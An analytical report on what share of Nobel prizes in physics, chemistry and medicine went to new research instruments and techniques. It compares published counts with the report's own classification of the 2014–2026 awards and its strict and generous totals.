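# How much Nobel-winning science came from new instruments and techniques

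## What do the science Nobel prizes reward, and why count the tools?

The Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry, and physiology or medicine are yearly awards for scientific work. The estate of Alfred Nobel, the Swedish engineer who invented dynamite, funds the prizes, which were first awarded in 1901. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences picks the laureates in physics and chemistry, and an assembly at Karolinska Institutet, a medical university in Stockholm, picks those in medicine. Many laureates found something in nature or explained it. Others built tools for finding things, such as a microscope, a particle detector, or a way of reading the order of letters in DNA. Estimates of the toolmakers' share of the prizes range from about a quarter to over four fifths, largely because the people counting disagree about what to include.

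### What Nobel asked for

In *The will of Alfred Nobel from 27 November, 1895*, Nobel left the interest on his fortune to the people who had done most for humankind "during the preceding year". The physics prize was for the most important "discovery or invention", the chemistry prize for the most important "discovery or improvement", and the prize in physiology or medicine only for the most important discovery. A new instrument therefore qualifies in physics as an invention and can pass in chemistry as an improvement, but a medicine committee that wants to honour a technique has to treat it as a discovery. Paul Lauterbur and Peter Mansfield, for example, received the 2003 medicine prize for "discoveries concerning magnetic resonance imaging", a way of taking pictures inside the body. Nobel did not mention theory in any of the three fields, so theorists also tend to be honoured for discoveries.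 Albert Einstein received the 1921 physics prize especially for his "discovery of the law of the photoelectric effect".

The one-year rule did not last. The Nobel Foundation's statutes let a committee honour older work if its significance has only recently become apparent. Lindahl, in *Science Has Partly Outgrown Nobel's Vision Of The Prizes*, explains that committees need this exception because they want results that other scientists have tested and accepted, and original work tends to meet resistance first. The 1995 prizes all went to contributions at least 15 or 20 years old, so a count of recent prizes mostly measures older science.

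Nobel also wrote of one "person" in each field, but the statutes let the awarding body split a prize equally between two works or honour two or three people jointly for a single work. No more than three people can share the whole prize. In physics, sharing began in 1902 with Hendrik Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman, according to Scientific American.

These rules affect the count. In 2005 Roy Glauber received half of the physics prize for his quantum theory of optical coherence. John Hall and Theodor Hänsch shared the other half for laser-based precision spectroscopy, including the optical frequency comb, a technique for measuring the frequency of light. An award means one separately motivated contribution, so this prize contains two awards, one for a theory and one for a tool. The tool's share of the prize is half if we count awards and two thirds if we count laureates. The statutes let each awarding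 body decide whether an institution can win, but the science prizes have only ever gone to individuals. Because of the limit of three, a detector that hundreds of people built is therefore recorded under three names at most.

Each award comes with a prize motivation, the short official phrase stating what the prize is for. Committee deliberations stay secret for at least 50 years, so anyone classifying recent prizes has to rely on the motivation and the background documents the awarding bodies publish with it.

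The awards have to be read one at a time, because the wording of their citations is a poor guide to which ones rewarded tools. In *Words for Nobel Prizes*, Morán-Mirabal and Rosu (2002) counted words in the physics and chemistry citations from 1901 to 2001. In physics they found "discovery" or "discoveries" 63 times, "method" 16 times, "invention" 11 times, and "theory" or "theories" 9 times. In chemistry the figures were 22, 15, 5 and 7. They left out medicine because only four awards there after 1918 lack the word "discovery". These counts make toolmaking look like a minor part of the prizes, but magnetic resonance imaging, which is a tool, was honoured as a discovery. Carl Bosch and Friedrich Bergius, meanwhile, shared the 1931 chemistry prize for the "invention and development of chemical high pressure methods", which are ways of manufacturing chemicals in bulk and have little to do with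 observing or measuring anything.

### Five kinds of award

Here, a tool is an instrument or technique that researchers use to observe, measure, manipulate or compute. There are five kinds of award to distinguish.

- A prize for a tool is an award for which the committee names a research instrument or technique as the achievement, in the motivation or in the official background. Donald Glaser's physics prize of 1960 is as plain as they come: "for the invention of the bubble chamber", a vessel of superheated liquid in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles.
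- A finding made with a new tool is an award for a result that a recently built instrument or recently developed technique made possible. Emilio Segrè and Owen Chamberlain won the 1959 physics prize for discovering the antiproton. Their group had produced it in 1955 at the Bevatron, a particle accelerator in Berkeley that had started up only the year before. The motivation does not mention the machine.
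- A theory prize goes to a theory, prediction or calculation. François Englert and Peter Higgs received the 2013 physics prize for work of 1964 on how subatomic particles acquire mass.
- A discovery from existing data is a finding that someone reached by reasoning or computing over measurements already made. James Watson and Francis Crick, who shared the 1962 medicine prize with Maurice Wilkins, took no X-ray pictures of DNA for their famous model. They built it to fit other people's measurements, above all those of Rosalind Franklin and Wilkins at King's College London.
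- A prize for a useful product rewards something for use outside research. Gustaf Dalén won the 1912 physics prize for automatic regulators for the gas lamps in lighthouses and buoys.

A narrow count includes only prizes for tools. A broad count also includes prizes for findings that a new tool made possible. Many awards fit none of the five kinds, such as those for discoveries made with equipment that had long been standard.

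Some prizes are hard to classify. The Academy honoured Cecil Powell in 1950 both for a photographic method of studying nuclear processes and for the mesons (short-lived subatomic particles) that he found with it, so his prize could count as one for a tool, a finding or some of each. Englert and Higgs were honoured for a theory, but only after detectors at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found the predicted particle in 2012. The DNA prize is the hardest to classify. It could count as a prize for reasoning over existing data, which is what Watson and Crick did, or for X-ray diffraction, which produced the data. Wilkins, who shared the prize, took some of the X-ray pictures himself.

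### Ideas or tools: the older dispute

The sorting reflects a disagreement about what moves science forward. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn described ordinary research as puzzle-solving under a paradigm, meaning the shared theories, procedures and model solutions from which scientists in a field form their expectations. In his account, a discovery starts with an anomaly, a result that violates those expectations, and is complete only when scientists have adjusted the theory so that the result is expected. A revolution begins with a growing sense that the existing paradigm no longer works adequately for some part of nature.

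Kuhn was interested in changes in how scientists see, and in the chapter *Revolutions as Changes of World View* he gives the discovery of Uranus as an example. At least seventeen times between 1690 and 1781, astronomers recorded a star in positions where Uranus must have been. William Herschel then looked at it through a much improved telescope of his own making, noticed that it showed a disk, and announced a comet. After several months of failed attempts to fit a comet's orbit, Anders Lexell suggested that it was a planet. Kuhn thought, with some hedging, that this new idea then helped astronomers find twenty asteroids in the first half of the nineteenth century with standard instruments. One can equally credit Herschel's better telescope, since ninety years of sightings had settled nothing and the inquiry began when he used it.

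The physicist Freeman Dyson argued that new tools have driven more scientific revolutions than new concepts have. In a talk excerpted in Rickard's *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions*, he complained that Kuhn had written almost exclusively about concepts and had misled a generation of students and historians. For Dyson, a concept-driven revolution explains old things in new ways, while a tool-driven one discovers new things that then have to be explained. He counted seven major concept-driven revolutions in the last five hundred years, which he attached to Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Einstein, Freud and quantum mechanics, and "about twenty" tool-driven ones, which would make roughly three quarters of the total tool-driven. His two main examples of the tool-driven kind are Galileo's telescope and the use of X-ray diffraction to find the structure of large biological molecules, in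 which he included the work of Crick and Watson.

Dyson thought concepts mattered as well as tools. In his 1999 book *The Sun, the Genome, and the Internet*, he traced science to the meeting of Greek philosophy, which supplied the concepts, and the skilled crafts, which supplied the tools (quoted in Lewtan, 2012, *Freeman Dyson on Tool-Creation, Technology, and What Makes a Scientific Revolution*).

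Dyson's figure of twenty is hard to use, because he said he would not attempt a complete list and gave no rule for what makes a revolution or for deciding what drove it. He was also unfair to Kuhn, whom he accused of generalising from quantum mechanics alone. Kuhn worked through the cases of oxygen, X-rays and the Leyden jar (an early device for storing electric charge), and he paid attention to apparatus. He recounts how Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier both ran a standard test on the gas we call oxygen. They mixed two volumes of it with one of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what was left. About one volume remained, as it would with ordinary air, so both men took the gas for a form of air. Much later Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide, and almost nothing remained. The standard test had relied on an assumption about which gases could exist. Kuhn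 called such assumptions "instrumental" expectations and argued that they played a decisive part in several discoveries.

His account of X-rays counts more directly against Dyson's view. Wilhelm Röntgen found them in 1895 when a screen glowed some distance from his shielded cathode ray tube. Such tubes were common in European laboratories, so other experimenters must have been producing X-rays for some time without knowing it. Röntgen was the first to notice the glow and follow it up, which he did over seven hectic weeks. The discovery had needed no new tool, and it won him the first Nobel Prize in Physics. X-rays then became one of the most productive tools in science.

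The importance of tools may differ by field. Dyson (2012) returned to the theme in the *Science* article *Is Science Mostly Driven by Ideas or by Tools?*, and the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar replied in Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology* that chemistry fits the tool-driven picture much better than physics does. He could name four concept-driven revolutions in chemistry, none as sweeping as Newton's or Einstein's. His explanation is that chemists and biologists study systems too complex to derive from first principles, so they learn more by measuring. This is hard to reconcile with Dyson's remark that most revolutions in physics have been tool-driven. A count of prizes could test Jogalekar's view, which implies that tools should matter more in chemistry and medicine than in physics.

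Jogalekar and Dyson both draw on Peter Galison, a historian of physics at Harvard, and Jogalekar speaks of "Galisonian" revolutions. Galison's *Image and Logic* (1997) tells the history of particle physics through its detectors. His outline of the book, *What can particle physicists count on?* (1999), sorts them into two traditions. Physicists in the image tradition took pictures with cloud chambers, nuclear emulsions and bubble chambers, while those in the logic tradition counted particles with Geiger counters, spark chambers and wire chambers. According to the review in American Scientist (1998), image physicists could accept a new particle on the evidence of one perfect photograph, but logic physicists trusted only large numbers of events. The traditions merged late in the twentieth century, once computers could assemble pictures from counts. The image tradition won Nobel prizes for Charles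 Wilson's cloud chamber (1927) and Glaser's bubble chamber, and the logic tradition won them for Walther Bothe's coincidence method (1954) and Georges Charpak's wire chamber (1992).

Galison drew a more modest conclusion than Dyson. In *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor* (1988), he rejected two pictures of science. The logical positivists, a group of philosophers centred on Vienna in the 1920s, had treated observation as the foundation, with theories coming and going on top. Kuhn and his allies put theory first, so that a break in theory breaks observation too. Galison proposed three layers (theory, experiment and instruments), whose breaks are staggered like the joints in brickwork. A tradition of instrument-building can then continue through a revolution in theory and hold the discipline together. He said he did not want to replace the older pictures with technological determinism.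 In the first years of high-temperature superconductors, experiments came ahead of theory, and the materials seemed so implausible in theory that some researchers hid the work from their bosses. In the 1980s, string theorists went ahead with no clear prospect of an experiment. If Galison is right, a count can give the proportion of prizewinning work that came from new tools in a particular field and period, but it cannot show that tools drive science in general.

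The best-known line in this dispute is a shortened version of a remark by the biologist Sydney Brenner: science advances through "new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, probably in that order". In *Life sentences*, Brenner (2002) traced it to his handwritten notes for a talk in Basel on 20 March 1980, where he spoke of the "interplay of techniques, discoveries and new ideas, probably in that order of decreasing importance". A report of the meeting in *Nature* on 5 June 1980 dropped "interplay" and "decreasing importance", and the shortened version went into a dictionary of quotations with the wrong date. The original clearly ranks the three by importance, whereas the popular version could be read as saying which comes first in time. The original also concerns only "our subject", by which Brenner meant biology, in a talk looking back on the 1970s. In the same talk he worried that young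 biologists felt material resources and logistics had come to count for more than ingenuity in parts of the field.

Who is right matters for a current forecast that AI will speed up science mainly by reasoning, which includes reading the literature, proposing hypotheses and working through existing data. If most major discoveries were waiting for somebody to have the right idea, cheap and fast reasoning should bring the next ones sooner. If most were waiting for an instrument that people had to design, build and debug, faster reasoning shortens only part of the wait. It doesn't shorten the time spent building, measuring or waiting. That time, as a fraction of the whole project, is the physical share. Toolmakers reason too, so a high count of tools would not by itself refute the forecast. Dyson's "about twenty" cannot settle how much of discovery is reasoning, but the Nobel record is at least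 a list that somebody else drew up, with an official reason for every award.

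## How many prizes went to an instrument or technique itself?

*Discovery tools* (Krauss 2026) contains the largest published count. Alexander Krauss, a researcher at the Spanish National Research Council and the London School of Economics, gathered all 533 discoveries that won a Nobel prize from 1901 to 2022. He classed 149 of them (28%) as methods or tools. The other 384 are experimental findings and theories.

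Krauss uses "method" to mean a systematic technique, such as a controlled experiment or a statistical test, and "tool" to mean an instrument, such as a telescope or an electron microscope, though in practice he uses the two words interchangeably. Both have to be general-purpose, so that researchers can apply them to different questions and often in different fields. He leaves out theoretical frameworks and plain mental work such as observing or forming hypotheses. Counting this way is close to what the previous section calls a narrow count.

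The 533 discoveries include economics, whose prize Sweden's central bank set up in Nobel's memory long after his death. Some economics prizes also went to methods (both halves of the 2003 prize were for ways of analysing time series), so leaving the field out would lower both of Krauss's numbers, and the share could rise or fall. Counting discoveries rather than prizes also affects the share. The four fields had at most 420 prizes by 2022, so he must have split many prizes into two or three discoveries. A prize for three separate findings therefore counts three times as much as a prize for a single microscope.

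Some of the inventions Krauss describes would fail a stricter test. Among the products of the great toolmaking laboratories, he lists the CCD (the image sensor in digital cameras and telescopes) and optical tweezers (which hold tiny objects in laser light), but also the transistor and the microchip, which fit better under useful products. From chemistry he adds organocatalysis, which uses small organic molecules to drive reactions, and click chemistry, a set of fast and reliable reactions for joining molecules. If all of these are among the 149, a stricter count would be somewhat below 28%.

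Krauss has good reason to want a high figure, because he writes that every major breakthrough is at its core a breakthrough in method and he wants universities to found "methods labs". He still classed nearly three quarters of the discoveries as something else, so I would be surprised if anyone using a similar definition got far above 28% for the whole record.

### Counts for physics alone

Bartneck and Rauterberg (2008), in *The asymmetry between discoveries and inventions in the Nobel Prize in Physics*, found that more than 70% of the physics prizes had gone to discoveries, leaving less than 30% for inventions. Some inventions, such as Dalén's lighthouse regulators, were not scientific tools, but Bartneck and Rauterberg found only three with a direct application for society. If that is right, nearly all the others were for scientists to use, so the share for inventions is close to the share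 for instruments and techniques themselves. They thought the share for inventions was too low. In *Physics Nobels should favour inventions* (2007), a letter to *Nature*, they had already pointed out that Nobel's will does not put discoveries ahead of inventions.

A column on the website 3 Quarks Daily has a higher figure for physics, with new techniques in 27 of 73 post-war prizes, or 37%.

Bartneck and Rauterberg also concluded that most of the prizes for inventions came at the beginning of the twentieth century. The wording of the prize motivations gives a different impression. Morán-Mirabal and Rosu compared word counts for the period up to 1950 with those for the years after. In physics, "invention" rose from 3 uses to 8, "method" from 7 to 9, and "development" from 5 to 14. In chemistry, "method" rose from 5 to 10 and "development" from 2 to 14.

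I don't think these words can show whether toolmaking became more or less common among the prizes, because the committees also changed how they wrote. "Recognition" and "service" appeared a combined 17 times in physics up to 1950 and never afterwards. "Theory" and "theories" rose from 1 to 8, so motivations became more specific about theories as well as tools.

### Greenwald's 63 of 77

The figure of over four fifths comes from *There is Nothing so Theoretical as a Good Method* by Greenwald (2012), a psychologist at the University of Washington. He used the prize motivation and press release to code each physics, chemistry and medicine award from 1991 to 2011 as "method" or "theory". He coded 63 awards as method and 14 as theory.

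| Field | Method | Theory | Method share | Method awards that used a new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 20 | 8 | 71% | 17 |
| Chemistry | 22 | 4 | 85% | 18 |
| Physiology or medicine | 21 | 2 | 91% | 9.67 |
| All three | 63 | 14 | 82% | 44.67 |

The fractions arise because Greenwald judged that one of the three laureates of the 2000 medicine prize had relied on an existing method. He also split two medicine awards evenly between method and theory, which together add one to each column.

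With only two categories, nearly every empirical finding goes under "method". Martin Perl shared the 1995 physics prize "for the discovery of the tau lepton", a heavy relative of the electron, and Greenwald coded this as a method that stimulated theory. He treated the discoveries of HIV, of the bacterium that causes stomach ulcers, and of the accelerating expansion of the universe similarly. For several of the medicine awards, he noted that the press release mentions no newly created method. So 82% is roughly the share of awards that did not go to a theory. It is good evidence that theory prizes are rare, especially in medicine, but we can infer very little from it about how many awards went to tools.

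Greenwald's second question, whether the laureates had created the method or used an existing one, is more useful here. He judged that 71% of the method awards, or 58% of all 77 awards, were for newly created methods. The ranking of the fields also changes, as the laureates had created the method in 85% of the method awards in physics and 82% of those in chemistry, but only 46% of those in medicine.

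Even 58% is far too high for a narrow count, because Greenwald's new methods include materials, products and organisms. He counts conductive plastics, the integrated circuit and in vitro fertilisation. He also counts the development of a new model organism (a species that biologists adopt for experiments), which brings in the 2001 medicine prize for work on cell division in yeast and sea urchins.

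It is possible to go through Greenwald's list again and keep only the awards whose motivation names an instrument or technique for research. On this report's own reading, that leaves 16 of the 77, or 21%:

- Six are in physics: particle detectors, neutron spectroscopy, neutron diffraction, the laser cooling and trapping of atoms, laser-based precision spectroscopy, and the CCD.
- Eight are in chemistry. They include the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies DNA, and two separate awards for nuclear magnetic resonance, which chemists use to work out the structure of molecules.
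- Two are in medicine: magnetic resonance imaging, and a way of altering chosen genes in mice.

Four more chemistry awards went to methods of making molecules. Adding them would bring the total to 20, or 26%. So the gap between Greenwald's 82% and Krauss's 28% comes almost entirely from what each man counted as a method.

### One prize, several categories

The classification of the prize for green fluorescent protein depends on the rule used. Osamu Shimomura, Martin Chalfie and Roger Tsien shared the 2008 chemistry prize "for the discovery and development" of this glowing jellyfish protein, which biologists attach to other proteins to watch them in living cells. Anyone counting words in the citation would record one discovery, one development and no method. Someone sorting prizes into discoveries and inventions would probably choose discovery, because the protein occurs naturally in jellyfish.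 Greenwald coded the award as a new method. It is also a prize for a tool in the sense used here, since the press release describes the protein as one of the most important tools in contemporary bioscience.

Classifications of the integrated circuit vary just as much. Jack Kilby received a share of the 2000 physics prize for his part in inventing it. Greenwald coded it as a new method and Krauss includes it in his list of laboratory innovations, but I would call it a useful product because most integrated circuits go into products unrelated to research. The tau lepton is a discovery according to the prize motivation, a method in Greenwald's coding, and a finding under the five kinds of award.

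Classifying these awards takes so much judgement that a second person should ideally do it independently, to show how often two people agree. Neither Greenwald nor Krauss mentions a second coder. Greenwald marked the 2003 chemistry prize, for channels in cell membranes, as "difficult to code" and wrote "probably" or "could be" beside others. His summary also lists three physics awards that relied on existing methods, although his remark beside the 2011 award describes it as the only one. Krauss gives mechanical rules for some of his other variables. For example, he counts a discovery as opening a new field only if a Google Scholar search for "field of" that subject returns at least 25 results. To decide what is a method, however, he gives a definition and relies on his own reading.

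### The prizes of 2026

Greenwald's count ends in 2011 and Krauss's in 2022, so neither covers the newest prizes. Two of the three science prizes announced between 5 and 7 October 2026 went to tools.

Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel shared the 2026 medicine prize for discoveries about "light-gated ion channels and optogenetics", according to the Nobel Assembly at Karolinska Institutet's *The Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 2026* (2026). Optogenetics switches nerve cells on and off with light. Karolinska Institutet's *The discovery sheds light on the brain's mysteries* (2026) traces it to the early 1990s, when Hegemann wanted to know how a single-celled alga detects light and swims towards it. He and Nagel later identified the protein responsible, channelrhodopsin. Blue light opens a channel in this protein, and charged particles flow into the cell and produce an electrical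 signal.

Deisseroth saw that the protein could control nerve cells. He and his colleagues put its gene into nerve cells in a dish, and the cells fired when blue light struck them. Two years later the group controlled nerve cells in the brains of living mice. Researchers could already see which cells were active while an animal did something, but they had no good way to test whether those cells caused the behaviour. With optogenetics they can turn one type of cell on or off and see whether the behaviour changes.

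The motivation mentions both a finding (the channels) and a technique. I count the prize as one for a tool because the committee's statement, which appears in Down To Earth's *2026 Medicine Nobel awarded for discoveries concerning light-gated ion channels and optogenetics* (2026), begins by saying that the prize is for optogenetics, "a method". The word "discoveries" is little evidence against this, since nearly every medicine motivation includes it.

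The 2026 physics prize went to one person, Francis Halzen of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (2026) cites him for "decisive contributions to the IceCube Neutrino Observatory" and for the discovery of high-energy neutrinos from distant space. The chair of the physics committee called IceCube "a fantastic instrument". Neutrinos are particles that pass through almost everything, but very occasionally one hits an atomic nucleus, and in clear ice the collision gives off a flash that light sensors can detect. Halzen first presented the idea of using the ice at the South Pole in 1988. The detector had to be enormous because high-energy neutrinos are so rare. IceCube, completed in 2011, consists of a cubic kilometre of ice with sensors in it.

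In chemistry, Henri Kagan and Kenso Soai shared the prize "for the discovery of non-linear effects and autocatalysis in asymmetric organic synthesis". Many molecules exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things use only one form of each amino acid, but chemists who made such molecules in a test tube used to get equal amounts of both. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2026* (2026) explains that in 1986 Kagan found a way to get a larger excess of one form than chemists had thought possible. In 1995 Soai described a reaction that could potentially yield a single form, and in 2003 he presented one that did.

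I count this prize as a finding because the motivation cites effects that the two men discovered, and the press release presents them mainly as the solution to an old puzzle about how one mirror image can come to dominate. There is some case for calling it a technique, since the Academy says the discoveries have been decisive for chemists who design reactions for making drugs. Greenwald would very likely have coded it as a method.

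### The prizes of 2014 to 2026

The awarding bodies gave 39 prizes in the three fields from 2014 to 2026. They divided seven of these between two contributions, which makes 46 awards. One coder classified the awards for this report, using the official motivations and, where these were unclear, the official explanations.

The label "finding" covers both results that depended on a new tool and results that did not, because the prize motivation rarely shows which. Awards labelled "possible tool" count only in the generous total. The table lists some awards for new molecules or materials as "other" because they fit none of the five kinds.

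| Year | Physics | Chemistry | Physiology or medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Efficient blue LEDs: product | Super-resolved fluorescence microscopy: tool | Cells of the brain's positioning system: finding |
| 2015 | Neutrino oscillations: finding | How cells repair DNA: finding | Therapy against roundworms: product; therapy against malaria: product |
| 2016 | Topological phases of matter: theory | Molecular machines: other | Autophagy, the cell's recycling system: finding |
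| 2017 | LIGO detector and gravitational waves: tool | Cryo-electron microscopy: tool | Control of the body clock: finding |
| 2018 | Optical tweezers: tool; high-intensity laser pulses: tool | Directed evolution of enzymes: possible tool; phage display: possible tool | Cancer therapy through the immune system: product |
| 2019 | Physical cosmology: theory; planet orbiting a Sun-like star: finding | Lithium-ion batteries: product | How cells sense oxygen: finding |
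| 2020 | Black hole formation: theory; compact object at the galaxy's centre: finding | Genome editing (CRISPR): tool | Hepatitis C virus: finding |
| 2021 | Modelling of Earth's climate: possible tool; disorder in physical systems: theory | Asymmetric organocatalysis: possible tool | Receptors for temperature and touch: finding |
| 2022 | Experiments with entangled photons: finding | Click and bioorthogonal chemistry: possible tool | Genomes of extinct hominins: finding |
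| 2023 | Attosecond pulses of light: tool | Quantum dots: other | Base modifications behind mRNA vaccines: finding |
| 2024 | Machine learning with neural networks: possible tool | Computational protein design: possible tool; protein structure prediction: tool | MicroRNA: finding |
| 2025 | Quantum tunnelling in a circuit: finding | Metal–organic frameworks: other | Peripheral immune tolerance: finding |
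| 2026 | IceCube and high-energy neutrinos: tool | Non-linear effects and autocatalysis: finding | Optogenetics: tool |

The table has no separate entry for discoveries made from existing data. The nearest case is the half of the 2024 chemistry prize given for protein structure prediction, because the program, AlphaFold, was trained on structures that other people had already measured. AlphaFold is also a computational technique that researchers now use, so I count it as a tool.

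### The doubtful cases

The 2020 chemistry prize is one of the easier ones to classify. It counts even in the strict total because its motivation is "for the development of a method for genome editing", and biologists use that method, CRISPR, to change a gene and see what happens. Doctors can also use CRISPR to treat patients, which would make it a product, and it grew out of a finding about how bacteria defend themselves against viruses, but neither fact changes what the motivation describes.

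I see the 2023 physics prize the same way. The laureates developed "experimental methods that generate attosecond pulses of light" short enough for studying how electrons move. An attosecond is a billionth of a billionth of a second. Part of the work began as an observation in 1987, when Anne L'Huillier found that a gas gives off overtones of the laser light passing through it. But the prize's official motivation includes both the technique and its use in research. The prize closely resembles Ahmed Zewail's 1999 chemistry prize, for showing that fast laser flashes can reveal atoms moving during a reaction.

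The neural network prize is much less clear. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton received the 2024 physics prize for "foundational discoveries and inventions" that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks. Researchers in many fields compute with such networks, which would make them a tool, but most of their use is outside research, and Hopfield's own network was a theoretical model of memory. The prize was also awarded for work that made machine learning possible, rather than for a particular technique that a laboratory would use. I count it in the generous total but not the strict one. I treat climate modelling the same way, since a climate model is both a theory of the climate and something researchers run on a computer.

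The click chemistry award is hard to classify because its prize citation covers two kinds of work. Click reactions are mainly a way of making molecules. Bioorthogonal reactions run inside living cells without disturbing them, so biologists can use them to label a molecule and follow it. A prize for bioorthogonal reactions alone would clearly have been for a tool. Krauss classifies click chemistry as a tool without qualification. I count the award only in the generous total, but including it in the strict total would also be reasonable and would raise chemistry's strict count from four to five.

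All five doubtful chemistry awards raise the question of whether a way of making molecules is a research tool. Directed evolution produces better enzymes, phage display picks out useful peptides and antibodies from very large collections, and protein design creates proteins that do not exist in nature. A chemist would probably count these methods as research tools, and Greenwald quotes the Academy describing an earlier method of synthesis, palladium-catalysed cross coupling, as a "chemical tool". Someone interested in how scientists come to observe and measure new things would probably disagree, since much of what these methods produce ends up as drugs or industrial enzymes.

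### Totals by field

| Field | Awards | Strict total | Generous total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 17 | 5 (29%) | 7 (41%) |
| Chemistry | 15 | 4 (27%) | 9 (60%) |
| Physiology or medicine | 14 | 1 (7%) | 1 (7%) |
| All three | 46 | 10 (22%) | 17 (37%) |

Counting by share of the prize makes little difference to the totals for these years. *Places of 'Invention and Discovery' and the Nobel Prize in Physics*, a study of the physics prizes from 1901 to 2019, proposes weighting every analysis by each laureate's share of the prize. If each contribution to a divided prize counts as half, the strict total is 8.5 of 39 prizes (22%) and the generous total is 13.5 (35%).

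The strict 22% is also close to the 21% for 1991 to 2011 from Greenwald's list. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures came from the same reading and any bias in it would affect both. Still, there is no sign in either period that prizes for tools have become much more or less common since 1991. Single fields have too few awards to show a trend. One more award in physics, for example, would change its share by six percentage points.

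Only medicine has a clearly low share in both periods, with 1 award in 14 recently and 2 in 23 before. This seems to go against Jogalekar's view that tools matter more in chemistry and medicine than in physics. But I would not read much into it, because the chemistry committee honours many of the tools that biologists use. All four of chemistry's strict awards since 2014 are for ways of studying or altering living things and their molecules, as were the earlier awards for PCR and green fluorescent protein. Nobel's will also limits the medicine committee to discoveries. Together, the two fields have 5 strict awards in 29, or 17%, still below physics. On the generous count they have 10 in 29, or 34%, against 41% for physics, so neither count supports Jogalekar's view. A narrow count may be the wrong test of it, though, since a field can depend heavily on new tools while its prizes go to the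 people who used them.

The wording of the motivation alone can also decide whether a prize counts as a tool award. In 2002 Raymond Davis and Masatoshi Koshiba shared half of the physics prize "for the detection of cosmic neutrinos". According to the press release that Greenwald quotes, this work involved a completely new detector, a tank in a mine that held 600 tonnes of fluid. The motivation does not mention the detector, so the prize is not among the 16 tool awards on his list. Halzen's prize is for much the same kind of achievement, but it counts as a tool award because the Academy named the observatory in the motivation.

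## How many other prize-winning discoveries needed a tool that was new?

The broad count adds findings that laureates could only have made with new equipment. Krauss gives the examples of two laureates who said that the important thing in science was to think in a new way. Lawrence Bragg worked out the structure of crystals with a newly developed X-ray spectrometer. Albert Szent-Györgyi isolated vitamin C with the help of the ultracentrifuge, a machine others had recently invented that separates substances by spinning them very fast.

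A new tool can therefore lead to a prize in three ways. The tool can be the achievement itself, as in 28% of the Nobel discoveries Krauss studied. Scientists can also build a tool and win for what they find with it, or they can make their discovery with a new tool that somebody else built.

Greenwald's coding gives rough limits for the three routes together. He credited 58% of awards to newly created methods and found that another 24% relied on an existing method. Some of those existing methods were probably recent and others old, so the broad count lies between 58% and 82%. It could be slightly lower, because some of the new methods he counted were products.

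The same calculation gives 61% to 71% for physics, 69% to 85% for chemistry and 42% to 91% for medicine. Jogalekar's view that chemistry depends more on tools than physics does has more support here than in the narrow count. Medicine could come first or last, depending on how many of its laureates adopted a tool that was new at the time.

Krauss's own answer is that every major discovery needed a new tool. In the publisher's summary of Krauss (2026), *The Engine of Scientific Discovery*, a new method or instrument "triggered" each of more than 750 discoveries, including all the Nobel-winning ones. That word could mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence:

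- The discoverers used the tool. Their own paper is enough to establish this.
- The tool was necessary, meaning that nothing else available would have given the same finding. Evidence for this includes earlier attempts that failed without the tool, or a calculation of how sensitive or powerful the equipment had to be. An independent discovery by other means would count against it.
- The tool was the scarce input, meaning that the question, the idea and the people were all in place and only the tool was missing. In that case the finding should come soon after the tool, and often from several groups at once. If the tool had been standing in laboratories for decades, something else was probably missing.

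Only scarcity tells us what would have brought a discovery forward. A tool can be necessary for a discovery without having held it up.

### Every discovery used some tool

The best evidence on use comes from Krauss (2024), in *Redefining the scientific method*. He combined the 533 Nobel-winning discoveries with 228 others from seven books that list the greatest scientists and discoveries, for a total of 761. He relied mainly on the paper that reported each discovery. He found that 71% of the discoverers had followed the scientific method as textbooks describe it, with observation, experiment and a test of a hypothesis. For discoveries since 1900, the share was 75%.

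All 761 discoveries, however, involved what he calls a "sophisticated" method or instrument, meaning an external resource that extends our senses or thinking and that other people can also use. Researchers used statistical methods in 62% of the discoveries, and centrifuges, spectrometers and X-ray diffraction in at least 10% each. One discovery can involve several of these tools.

The figures for single instruments are useful, but Krauss's definition nearly guarantees the 100%, because it counts mathematics as a sophisticated method. Roger Penrose's mathematical proof about black holes passes, and so do Feynman diagrams (a way of drawing and calculating how particles interact) and the Nash equilibrium in game theory, though none of these involved an observation or an experiment. Nearly any modern research paper would pass, including the many that discovered nothing important, because theoretical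 physicists almost always use mathematics and experimenters almost always use an instrument or a statistical test. Krauss looked only at major discoveries, so his data cannot show whether the scientists who made them used more or better tools than others did.

The 1973 medicine prize is one of the few that might have failed the test of using a sophisticated method. Konrad Lorenz shared it for work on animal behaviour, much of which he did by raising geese and watching them. A definition of "sophisticated method" that includes this would probably include almost every scientist's work.

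Krauss also concludes that sophisticated tools are "a necessary condition for discovery in contemporary science", but the fact that everyone used them does not show that they were necessary. Scientists generally use the best equipment they can get, even when something older or simpler would have been enough. A biologist who separated a protein with an ultracentrifuge might have been able to use chromatography instead, and would not necessarily have mentioned this in the paper.

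### How new was the tool?

The 2024 study covers any tool, new or old. For his 2026 paper, Krauss coded whether each discovery relied on a new tool, which he defines as one that was "recently developed and applied for the first time to the given problem". The word "recently" leaves much to the coder's judgment. Krauss also treats borrowing a technique from another field as one way of developing a new method. His example is nuclear magnetic resonance, which physicists invented and other researchers later used in chemistry, medicine and biology. But original research nearly always applies some technique to a problem for the first time. If that is enough to make a tool new, the share of discoveries that relied on a new tool will be close to 100%, however many of them used a recently invented one.

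The tool used to find the structure of DNA was new if we date it from Franklin's particular set-up, but not if we date it from the start of X-ray diffraction, which Krauss puts at 1912, 41 years before Watson and Crick published their model. William Astbury had taken X-ray pictures of DNA in the 1930s, but they were too blurred to give the structure. Franklin had better samples and a finer X-ray beam, and she controlled the humidity around the DNA fibres, which affects their form.

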